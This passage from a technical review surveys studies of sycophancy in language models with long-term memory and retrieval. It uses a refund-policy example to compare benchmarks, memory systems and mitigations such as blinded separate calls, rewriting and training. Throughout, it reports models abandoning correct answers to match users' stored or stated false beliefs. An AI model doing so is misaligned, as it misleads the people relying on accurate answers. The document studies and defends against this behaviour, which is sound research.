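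On science and medicine, the largest increase was for Qwen 3.5 with Mem0, from 3.5% to 14.4%. Bensal and colleagues write that memory increased sycophancy in every condition, but MiniMax 2.5 was slightly less sycophantic with MemOS (4.9%) than with the full conversation (5.7%). The moral dilemmas may be more vulnerable because a user's values can seem relevant to them. In one, a parent must decide whether to change a baby's nappy immediately. Mem0 recorded that the user was a busy mother who thought a short delay was fine if the baby seemed comfortable, and the model switched to the wrong answer. It may have treated her view as a preference to respect, which would make less sense for a chemistry question.

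### What the notes leave out

To find the cause, Bensal and colleagues varied the stored text and the prompt around it separately. With a minimal prompt, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas was 12.6% with the full conversation and 27.7% with the notes. Putting the full conversation into the prompt normally used for memories raised sycophancy from 12.6% to 21.4%. These results support their view that extraction is the main cause, but the way the prompt presents the text also matters.

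Sycophancy seems to depend more on what the notes contain than on how short they are. When a language model wrote summaries of different lengths instead of notes, sycophancy stayed fairly flat across the lengths and averaged about half the rate seen with notes. Mem0 mostly records what the user said and omits the assistant's corrections.

A further experiment with GPT-5.2 supports this explanation. The assistant in the earlier conversation either agreed with the user's misconception or firmly rejected it. With Mem0, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas hardly changed, at 43.7% after agreement and 42.1% after rejection. With Zep, which also stores some of the assistant's statements, sycophancy fell from 24.8% after agreement to 15.7% after rejection.

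If the user eventually accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%. A customer who writes "You're right, it's 30 days" would therefore leave a much safer record than one who closes the chat without agreeing, even if the assistant gave both the same correct answer.

Deleting dangerous notes after they are stored may be difficult. Bensal and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether the answering model would abandon a correct answer, given a note, a question or both. The small model usually predicted poorly, although the few hundred questions used to train it may have been too few.

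They then tried three changes to Mem0. The first added a warning to the prompt that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions. The second relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's before extraction, so that Mem0 would take notes on both sides. The third replaced the notes with a short summary that recorded who had said what. Separately, they used 1,986 questions about long dialogues to test whether the memory remained useful.

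| Version | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas | Correct answers on the recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Mem0 | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes on both speakers | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary instead of notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best, though its rate on the moral dilemmas was still about twice the 6.1% with the full conversation. It also could not update earlier summaries, so contradictory claims could pile up over months. With the relabelling, the notes attributed the assistant's corrections to the user. One note described a user as holding "conflicting views" when the user had said one thing and the assistant the other. In the refund example, the note might record both 30 and 60 days as the customer's belief.

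### Useful memories and harmful ones

An assistant that stored nothing would avoid these mistakes, but the customer would have to explain in every conversation that they prefer email to phone calls. A fair test of a memory system therefore has to include questions for which the model should use a memory. Xiang and colleagues divided MemSyco-Bench into five tasks for this purpose. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash did each one correctly with the full earlier dialogue and with two of the seven memory systems in the test:

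| What the model should do | Full dialogue | Mem0 | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a factual question without using a user's belief as evidence | 61.7% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| Apply a preference only where it belongs | 79.0% | 28.0% | 83.0% |
| Follow evidence that conflicts with a memory | 59.7% | 41.7% | 82.6% |
| Use the current version of a preference that has changed | 77.7% | 56.9% | 73.4% |
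| Use a valid preference when giving advice | 60.3% | 55.3% | 58.3% |

Without memory, the model answered 74.3% of the factual questions correctly and gave the answer suggested by the user's belief 18.7% of the time. With each of the seven memory systems, it answered 56–63% correctly and followed the user's belief 32–43% of the time.

Here, 32.7% of answers based on the full conversation followed the user's belief, which was no safer than the best memory systems. In MIST, the full conversation was far safer than the notes. This may be because the assistant in MIST corrects the user's misconception, so the full conversation contains the correction as well as the claim. A full conversation offers less protection if nobody in it challenged the claim.

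Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. Xiang and colleagues found that in 61–62% of the errors Qwen3-8B made with Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, the system had retrieved the relevant memory. When the evidence and a memory conflicted, A-Mem always retrieved both, but the model answered only 25.9% of the questions correctly. LightMem retrieved the conflicting memory without the evidence on 89% of these questions, and the model got all of those wrong.

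Warning DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate raised its accuracy on conflicts by 31.6 points with the full dialogue and 9.8 points with A-Mem, but made it 13 to 21 points worse at using valid preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points across the settings tested.

### Failure rates in PersistBench

Pulipaka and colleagues also separated harmful from useful memories, but gave each model a ready-made list of 4 to 16 notes in its system prompt, so their experiment tests how models use notes, without errors from extraction or search. In 200 cases, a note about a user's belief or identity could bias an answer that should have been objective. In another 200, the model could bring in a note from an unrelated part of the user's life, such as a health problem in a reply about work. The remaining 100 required the model to use its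 notes.

The median failure rates across 18 models were 97.8% for sycophancy, 53% for intrusion and 16.5% for using relevant memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy failure rate, at 59%, but failed to use relevant memories properly in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use them properly in only 2% of cases, but its sycophancy failure rate was 87.5%.

These figures don't measure how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find cases that made models fail, then kept those that made other models fail too. They also gave each model three attempts at each sycophancy and intrusion case and counted the case as failed if any attempt was bad. Under this rule, a model that failed half its attempts, independently, would fail 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of cases. The sycophancy cases also include undue deference to a user's identity or expertise,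 so many may not involve endorsing a false claim. But turning the memories off greatly reduced the failures, which shows that the memories contributed to them.

Filtering the notes involved the same trade-off as Xiang and colleagues' warning. Admitting only notes whose embeddings closely matched the question's reduced average sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures on useful memories from 20% to 97%. Using a language model to choose the notes hardly changed sycophancy, perhaps because a user's belief about a subject is relevant to a question about it. The 60-day note would pass such a filter for the same reason.

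### Personal profiles and agreement

Memory can also make a model more agreeable when no stored claim is at issue. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a February 2026 news item from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, warned that long conversations can lead a model to mirror a user's views. It is very probably based on *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025).

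Researchers collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students, averaging 90 messages per student. A language model condensed these into personal profiles. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

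Without earlier context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave agreeable replies 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. Adding the profile raised these rates by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, while adding the original conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although the original conversations raised Llama's rate by 25 points.

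The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have had more influence than the user information. Unrelated conversations without personal details also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points. The experiment concerned personal advice, so it can't show whether a profile would make a support assistant more likely to accept a false refund period. But it gives developers a reason not to add "personalise your answer" to prompts about company policy.

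### MemAdapter

Even accurate memories can lead to wrong answers. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected questions whose stored memories were all accurate and relevant, and found that adding them reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 75 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

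In one of their examples, the memory records that the user is a cardiologist. This is a good reason to use technical language when explaining a heart treatment. It is no reason to recommend the treatment the user prefers if the evidence about the patient supports another. MemAdapter tries to make this distinction after retrieval, in three steps:

1. For each memory, a language model imagines different tasks in which it might come up and works out what the memory could justify in each.
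2. The model compares these limits with the current question and evidence, then writes an instruction such as "use this only to choose the level of detail".
3. It writes the answer along with a private record of the source for each part, and checks that no memory has been used beyond its instruction.

MemAdapter, used with Mem0 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised accuracy from 44.6% to 87.9% on the three MemSyco-Bench tasks in which a memory should not decide the answer. On PersistBench, it reduced the sycophancy failure rate from 77–82% to 51–59% across five memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Sol, overall accuracy on MemSyco-Bench improved with all five memory systems, but scores for using valid preferences fell by 4 to 9 points with three of them.

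Much of MemAdapter's benefit may come from giving the model more chances to think. In a test with a simple retrieval system, average accuracy was 70.4% without intervention, 84.2% with three ordinary rounds of reflection and 89.9% with MemAdapter. The imagined tasks therefore account for only part of the 19.5-point gain. On tasks where memory should not decide the answer, a plain instruction against sycophancy scored within a point of MemAdapter with the same retrieval system, but 24 points below it with Mem0.

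That instruction also improved the model's use of valid and updated preferences, whereas the warning that Xiang and colleagues tested on the same model made it worse at using valid ones, so the exact wording of these instructions may matter a great deal. MemAdapter also greatly improved answers with LightMem, which is hard to explain because LightMem had often failed to retrieve the necessary evidence, and a method that works after retrieval can't supply it. The model may sometimes have found the right answer by rejecting the one that the memory suggested. Several of the researchers also worked on MemSyco-Bench, so an independent test would be useful.

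### What to write down, and where

The support assistant's memory could record more than the bare claim. An entry for the refund conversation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Refunds run for 60 days |
| Speaker | Customer |
| Date | 3 March |
| Kind | Claim about company policy |
| Status | Rejected, because the current policy gives 30 days |

The speaker and date serve the same purpose as references on knowledge-graph facts, but they don't guarantee that a model will treat the claim with caution. Some of the notes in MIST began with "User believes", and models still followed them. One said that the user believed a man should break up with his girlfriend by text message, and the model changed its correct answer to agree. In another case, the model followed a MemOS note that gave both the speaker and the date. Bensal and colleagues did not compare the same notes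 with and without these labels, so we can't tell from these examples whether labels help on average. The closest they came was testing a summary that identified both speakers. It worked better than ordinary notes, but it also contained the assistant's corrections. They propose extracting notes that keep the user's and the assistant's positions separate, but they did not test this.

The results on recording a claim's status are mixed. The large drop in sycophancy after a user accepted a correction suggests that recording the outcome can help. Some of Mem0's notes on such changes read "User previously believed" or "User now understands". But Bronder's "unchecked" label did not stop Claude from using a false record. A label such as "Rejected, because the current policy gives 30 days" may work better because it gives the model the right answer as well as a warning, but neither experiment compared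 the two labels.

Dates are most useful if the software acts on them. In Xiang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B was right 53.1% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the updated version of a preference, and 26.4% of the time when it retrieved both the old and new versions. The questions in the two groups differed, so the old note may not explain the whole gap. Still, retiring an outdated note seems safer than expecting the model to choose between two dates.

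The "kind" field separates preferences from claims about the world. "I prefer email" can go into the customer's profile, because the customer is the best authority on it. "My parcel arrived broken" can also go there, recorded as the customer's report about a particular order. "Refunds run for 60 days" should not become a profile fact, because the customer's belief does not determine the company's policy. Xiang and colleagues distinguish factual memories from preferences, but note that memory systems usually put both into the same context. Ning and colleagues report that another method, Structured Memory, organised memories by subject but left most of the sycophancy in place. Sorting by subject would not separate the customer's claim from the policy, since both concern refunds.

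A shared store needs stricter rules, because a false entry would affect every customer. The assistant could file the 60-day claim as a proposed correction, in a queue that it never searches for answers. An employee responsible for refunds would check the claim against company notices. If the refund period had changed, the employee would update the policy, cite the notice as the source, and record the customer only as the person who reported the problem. The company could then learn from customers' valid corrections without letting the assistant rewrite the policy during a chat.

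Bensal, Xiang, Pulipaka, Ning and their colleagues all tested memories about individual users, so their results don't measure how well such a review would work. A company could test it by submitting both true and false corrections and recording how many of each the reviewers approved. It could also record how long customers received the old answer while a true correction waited.

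## Which designs separate stored evidence from user claims, and how well do they work?

In the strictest design, a language model answers the customer's question without receiving the customer's claims. The system calls a model several times. Each call is a separate request with its own context, so text from one call reaches another only if the software copies it there.

For the refund message, "Refunds run for 60 days, so please confirm mine from day 45", the design works like this:

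1. A model splits the message into a neutral question, "How long is the refund period?", and a list of the customer's statements. The list contains a claim about company policy (refunds run for 60 days) and a detail of the order (it is 45 days old).
2. The system searches the store with the neutral question alone. In a new call, a model answers from the passages, giving 30 days and citing the current policy.
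3. The system checks each statement against the proper source. The policy contradicts the 60 days, and the order record confirms the 45.
4. A model writes a reply that states the difference. The refund period is 30 days, not 60, so the customer is too late.

As formulas:

q = neutral(x)

a = answer(q, E)

reply = compose(x, a)

- x is the customer's message.
- q is the neutral question.
- E is the evidence store.
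- a is the answer from the store.

Here x can affect a only through q, unlike in the formula for RAG. If two messages produce the same neutral question, their senders have the same chance of receiving each possible answer, whatever they believe. An exact graph query gives a similar guarantee and could serve as the answer step.

The guarantee does not cover the two steps that still take x as input. Rewriting x can leave a false premise in the search query q. The model that writes the reply also receives the customer's insistence, which may lead it to abandon the answer.

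The invented probabilities from the RAG example illustrate how much these leaks could reduce accuracy. The system gave the right refund period with probability 0.69 when the customer made no claim and 0.34 when the customer mentioned 60 days. Perfect rewriting would raise the 0.34 to 0.69. If the 60 days survives in 10% of rewritten questions, the probability is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.34 ≈ 0.66. If the final writer then replaces 15% of the right answers with the customer's figure, the probability drops to about 0.56. Together, the leaks would remove more than a third of the improvement from perfect rewriting.

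### Turning a claim into a question

Dubois and colleagues compared two ways of rewriting a user's statement as a question before answering it. In the first, the model rewrote the statement and answered the question in a single call, with the original statement still in its context. In the second, one model wrote the question and another model received only that question, in a separate call. They also tested an instruction not to be sycophantic, and a control in which the model answered the original statement.

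Their statistical estimates, converted into odds, give this comparison:

| Treatment | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to the control |
|---|---|
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| Question rewritten and answered in one call | 0.38 |
| Question rewritten in one call and answered in another | 0.19 |

Moving the answer to a separate call halved the odds again. This comparison is closest to the refund design, but Dubois and colleagues leave open whether the effect holds for questions with a correct answer or in longer conversations.

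Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) measured the accuracy of a two-step design in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*. A model first extracted the question and any useful context from a user's message, leaving out the user's opinion. A second call then answered from the extract alone. They used Llama-2-70B-chat and 200 trivia prompts in which the user hesitantly suggested a right answer, suggested a wrong one or rejected the right one. When a user guessed that Johnny Depp played in the band Dogstar, the model agreed, but it correctly named Keanu Reeves when it answered from the extract.

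| What the answering model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original message with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| Original message and an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| Original message and the rewritten version | 74.5% |
| Rewritten version only | 80.3% |
| Question to which no opinion had been added | 82.0% |

Rewriting the user's message to remove opinions recovered 17.5 of the 19.2 points lost when the opinions were included. It also removed the advantage the model had gained when the user suggested the right answer. The experiment shows that rewriting can protect answers drawn from a model's parametric knowledge. It did not test whether rewriting also improves a search.

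### Premises that survive the rewriting

A rewriter that only turns statements into questions would miss many false premises. Dubois and colleagues told the model to repeat the input unchanged if it was already a question, so "Which form do I need for my 60-day refund?" would keep its false premise.

Rewriting a statement as a question can also leave the error in place. "Refunds run for 60 days" becomes "Do refunds run for 60 days?", which is less likely to make the model agree but could still distort a text search. The neutral question therefore has to leave out the claimed value. Software could catch some failures by checking the neutral question for values from the list of policy claims.

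The rewriter can also remove too much. If a customer mentions that the jacket was a clearance item and the rewriter leaves this out of the neutral question, the answering model may give the standard 30-day limit instead of the 14-day limit for clearance items. The rewriter has to keep the details that identify the right policy and remove the customer's claims about the policy's terms.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports both kinds of error. GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B had a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. They had to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, while disregarding race and gender. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in the prompts it sent, but 18–33% of them contained a gendered pronoun,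 as did 65–78% of Qwen's. The word "she" reveals the person's gender much as "my 60-day refund" reveals the customer's belief. Some prompts described the case but left out the question, which the fresh copy had no other way to see.

Even when told to disregard race and gender or to imagine not knowing them, the models used the tool in only 8–35% of cases. A support system's software should therefore make the separate call every time, rather than letting the model decide.

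### The model that writes the reply

Christian and Mazor also tested the last step, in which a model has the answer from a blinded call but still knows what the user wants. They wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing over cleaning, each with both sides' full accounts. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labeled as the user's. The model had to side with "You" or "Them".

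Labelling a side as the user's instead of the opponent's raised GPT-4.1's log-odds of favouring it by an average of 9.3, enough to turn a probability of 1% into 99%. For Qwen, the average shift was 16.1.

The researchers then supplied a verdict from a copy of the model that was given only random-letter labels for the parties, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed this verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. Both followed it more often when it favoured the user than when it didn't (83% against 76% for GPT-4.1, and 94% against 89% for Qwen). Both of these Qwen rates are above its overall 85%, so the three figures can't all describe the same trials and the exact numbers are uncertain. Christian and Mazor still found significant sycophancy after the blinded verdict, though much less than with instructions alone.

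A support assistant could therefore look up 30 days correctly and still write a reply that grants the refund. The simplest protection is a fixed template that inserts the stored figure, so that no model has a chance to change it. If a model has to write the reply, the system can give it the answer and the neutral list of statements instead of the original message:

reply = compose(c, a)

Here c is the list, with an entry such as "customer stated 60 days". The writer can still correct the mistake, but it does not read the customer's anger, job title or repeated demands. It can't respond to them either, so the reply may seem cold to someone who is upset. The system can also reject the finished reply if its refund period differs from a. These protections follow from how the system passes text between its parts, but Christian and Mazor did not test them.

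### Instructions and opposite cases

Leaving the user's claim in the prompt and telling the model to disregard it worked badly in the dispute experiment, though it would take less work. Qwen's average shift towards the user stayed above 11 under every instruction. Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a shift of 5.9 against the user.

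*SWAY* offers a way to measure such shifts when a question has no agreed answer. It compares how often a model says "yes" when the user leans towards yes with how often it does so when the user leans towards no:

S = log₁₀[(P(yes | user leans yes) + τ) / (P(yes | user leans no) + τ)]

The constant τ, set to 0.000001, prevents division by zero. If a model answers "yes" to 60% of questions in one condition and 30% in the other, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A score of zero means the user's leaning made no difference to the overall rate. A negative score means the model moved away from the user's view.

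A prompt for reducing sycophancy uses the same comparison in ten worked examples. In each, a model identifies what the user suggests, determines what it would answer if the user suggested the opposite, and then works out its answer without either suggestion. For the refund message, the model would determine what it would answer if the customer had said 14 days. The policy clause gives 30 days in both cases, so the customer's figure should not affect the answer.

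On 500 debate questions, this prompt reduced Llama 4 Scout's score from 0.97 to 0.07 when the user sounded fairly sure. When the user sounded certain, it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02, but the small model Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to disagree with confident users, and the prompt strengthened that tendency, lowering its score to −0.37.

Simply instructing models not to be sycophantic was unreliable, and it made Llama more sycophantic. The paper contradicts itself about Claude Opus, reporting in one place that the instruction only partly reduced its sycophancy and in another that it overcorrected.

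The comparison gives the reasoning prompt an advantage. With the plain instruction, the models had to answer with a single token, while the longer prompt gave them examples and room to write out steps. Some of the improvement may come from that extra room and not from considering the opposite case. A fairer control would have used the same examples without the step about the opposite suggestion.

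With the reasoning prompt, Claude Sonnet still responded to evidence, at least on these debatable questions. The experiment can't show whether the answers became more accurate. The prompt leaves the user's claim in the context, so in a RAG system it would not correct a search that the claim had already distorted.

### Clearing the conversation

If the customer has argued for several messages, rewriting only the latest one leaves the earlier ones in the context. Shnaidman tested ways of recovering after a user had argued for a wrong answer, using 14 model-benchmark pairs. A pair counted as recovered only if its average results almost matched those from a fresh conversation. For example, the probability of the user's wrong answer had to be within 0.025 of its original value, and accuracy could fall by at most one percentage point.

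| What happened after the argument | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 of 14 |
| The user admitted that the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| A system message warned about the pressure | 2 of 14 |
| The model had to verify its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| A reconstruction of the task and its facts replaced the conversation | 12 of 14 |
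| The software deleted the argument | 14 of 14 |

Adding a message while leaving the argument in the conversation rarely worked, even when the user took the claim back. In five combinations with a strong lasting effect, Shnaidman removed the argument one message at a time. The probability of the wrong answer was 0.462 above its normal level with the full argument, 0.408 above without the most insistent message, and 0.278 above without the two most insistent messages. It returned to normal only when every message in the argument was removed.

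Deletion works almost by definition, because the model then receives nearly the same text as in a fresh conversation, but it would also remove the customer's order number and purchase date. A summary or reconstruction can keep these details, and is close to what the neutral step would have to do with a long chat. Even these methods failed in two or three combinations, which is a reason to test the rewriter on arguments as well as single messages.

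Control conversations that mentioned the false answer without the same pressure raised its probability by 0.046–0.165, compared with 0.303 after an argument for it and a request to ignore that argument. This somewhat supports sending the final writer a neutral list of statements instead of the full exchange. But a mention still had some effect, so the answering call should not receive the list.

### Labels for each source

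Another design keeps everything in one call and labels each piece of text by its source. The simplest labels are ordinary words, such as "Current policy, valid from 1 January" above the refund clause and "Customer's statement, not verified" above the message. The markers in chat templates serve a similar purpose.

Developers could train a model to use such channels for evidence. They might put the sentence "Refunds run for 60 days" in the evidence channel of one example and the user channel of another, and reward the model for relying on it only when it appears in the evidence channel. They could also attach the source to every token's numerical representation, so that the model doesn't have to infer the source from a marker many lines earlier.

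All of these methods still feed the claim into the same computation as the evidence. The model uses attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens, so the "60" in the customer's message can make "60" more likely in the answer even if it is labeled as unverified. How much the label helps depends on what the model has learned about labels. A separate call doesn't include the number unless the rewriter has left it in.

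Weston and Sukhbaatar gave Llama both versions of the message, introducing the original as "possibly biased" and the rewritten version as unbiased. Accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 80.3% for the rewritten version alone, a difference of about 12 answers in 200. The label was a few words in a prompt for a 2023 model, so a newer model trained to distinguish input channels might do better.

Christian and Mazor found a larger gap when models made decisions about people. They showed the models a scenario that included race and gender, then a redacted version, and told them to imagine that they had never seen the original. This removed any detectable preference for a particular race or gender, but it moved the models' answers further from those of a copy that had received only the redacted version. Compared with no intervention, the average distance in log-odds rose from 3.9 to 7.3 for GPT-4.1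 and from 1.3 to 3.8 for Qwen. Giving the models the copy's answer brought the distance below the no-intervention level.

Attributing a claim to the user also had little effect by itself. When Dubois and colleagues had a model change "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering, the odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by about a fifth. Telling the model not to be sycophantic cut the odds in half.

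Labels are still useful in the last step, because the final writer has to distinguish the customer's statement from the policy's to explain how they differ.

### Training models to disregard opinions

Training can make a model less responsive to user claims without any extra calls. Wei and colleagues did this in 2023 with true and false claims made from labelled texts in 17 public datasets, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. They added a user who agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of whether it was true, so a model could do well only by judging the claim itself.

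The method worked only with claims that the model could already judge. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, training on that claim teaches it to agree or disagree at random. The researchers therefore tested each model on 100,000 examples without the user's opinion and removed those it got wrong. Without this step, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM behaved erratically after training.

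The added examples contained no mathematics, but with the filtering, the larger models rejected false sums almost every time, even when the user endorsed them. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead began to agree with all of them. On questions of opinion, the models repeated the user's view 4.7–10% less often.

For a support assistant, this training has two weaknesses. The model has to learn to rely on the retrieved clause because it has no other source for the company's refund period, but the training examples contained no retrieved evidence. The examples also teach the model that a user's opinion is never informative, which is wrong when a customer has read a new notice. Ma and colleagues found that training a model to resist pressure can make it rely less on good evidence.

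Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, aimed to train a model to keep its answer under pressure but change it with the evidence. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward had separate terms for resisting pressure, keeping to the supplied context, holding a consistent position, avoiding undue agreement and being factually correct. The term for keeping to the context lowers the reward for a model that never changes its answer.

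Mohsin and colleagues trained five models, and sycophancy fell on every measure in all of them. On SycophancyEval, a set of tests from Sharma and colleagues, the training reduced the effect of suggested answers by 17 points in the best case. The training examples had not used that form of pressure, which is evidence that the resistance carries over to new wording. However, even a well-trained model still reads the user's claim along with the evidence.

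### Comparing the designs

| Design | Where it limits the user's claims | Main cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question answered in a separate call | Search and answering context | At least one more call; correct suggestions lose their effect | Moderate: good results on debatable and trivia questions, without a search |
| Rewriting and answering in one call | Answering context, in part | A slightly longer response | Moderate: three commercial models, debatable questions only |
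| Instruction not to be sycophantic | Answering context, in part | Almost nothing to run; may turn the model against the user | Mixed: helped in some tests and backfired in others |
| Reasoning about the opposite claim | Answering context, in part | A longer response; some overcorrection | Moderate: six models, no correct answers to check |
| Clearing or rebuilding the conversation | Earlier messages | Possible loss of useful details; an extra call for a summary | Strong for small open models on multiple-choice questions |
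| Labels for each source | Answering context, in part | A few more tokens | Weak: indirect tests with older models |
| Training | Answering context, in part | New training; possible loss of valid corrections | Moderate: several models, but little on retrieved evidence |

A developer can combine these methods. A model trained to keep to its context could write the final reply in the strict design, and the answer step could include a search for counter-evidence. None of the methods helps if the store already contains the customer's claim as a company fact, so the rules for long-term memory have to prevent that.

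In the strict design, text that the answering call never receives can't affect its answer, however readily the model accepts users' claims. This follows from the design itself, but experiments are needed to measure how often the rewriter lets a premise through and how often the final writer overrules the answer. The figures from Christian and Mazor come from decisions about people and disputes between two parties, so the rates for refund questions could be much higher or lower.

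The extra calls add cost and delay, but possibly not in proportion to their number. Only the answering call has to read the retrieved passages, which usually make up most of the text. The other calls handle a short message and a short answer, and a small, fast model might be good enough for the rewriting. A long message with pasted documents would cost more, because the rewriter has to read it all and may need to copy parts of it. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes made mistakes when copying long texts.

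### When the customer disputes the answer

The customer might reply, "No, it's 60 days. Are you sure?" This message contains no new question about refunds, so the system needs to have saved the neutral question, q, from the previous turn. It can then run the same search again or reuse the stored answer. Repeating the claim doesn't change q, so the answer remains 30 days.

The final writer, however, faces the pressure again with each challenge. If it had an independent 15% chance of giving in to each challenge, the chance that it would give in at least once in four challenges would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. Real challenges are not independent, but a weakness that seems small in one exchange can become serious in a long conversation. A fixed template would keep the chance at zero.

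A customer who pastes in a dated notice needs different treatment, because the strict design would otherwise discard the notice along with the claims. The system could look for the same notice in the company's own records. If it finds the notice there, or an employee confirms it, the notice joins the evidence for this question:

a = answer(q, E + n)

Here n is the confirmed notice. The answering model can now read the notice without reading the customer's argument. If an unsupported claim prompts the system to look for recent policy changes, it can use a fixed query that doesn't contain the customer's figure.

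None of the experiments on rewriting and blinded calls included a user who disputed an answer from retrieved passages. Dubois and colleagues and Weston and Sukhbaatar used single messages, and Christian and Mazor recorded one final verdict per dispute. In Shnaidman's conversations, the user had stopped arguing before the recovery began. Pagadala and colleagues combined an insistent user with fixed passages, and their setup would suit a test of the strict design, in which a single-call system and one with a separate answering call receive the same passages and insistent messages. Some of the users should have a genuine new notice, so that a system can't get a perfect score by refusing every correction.
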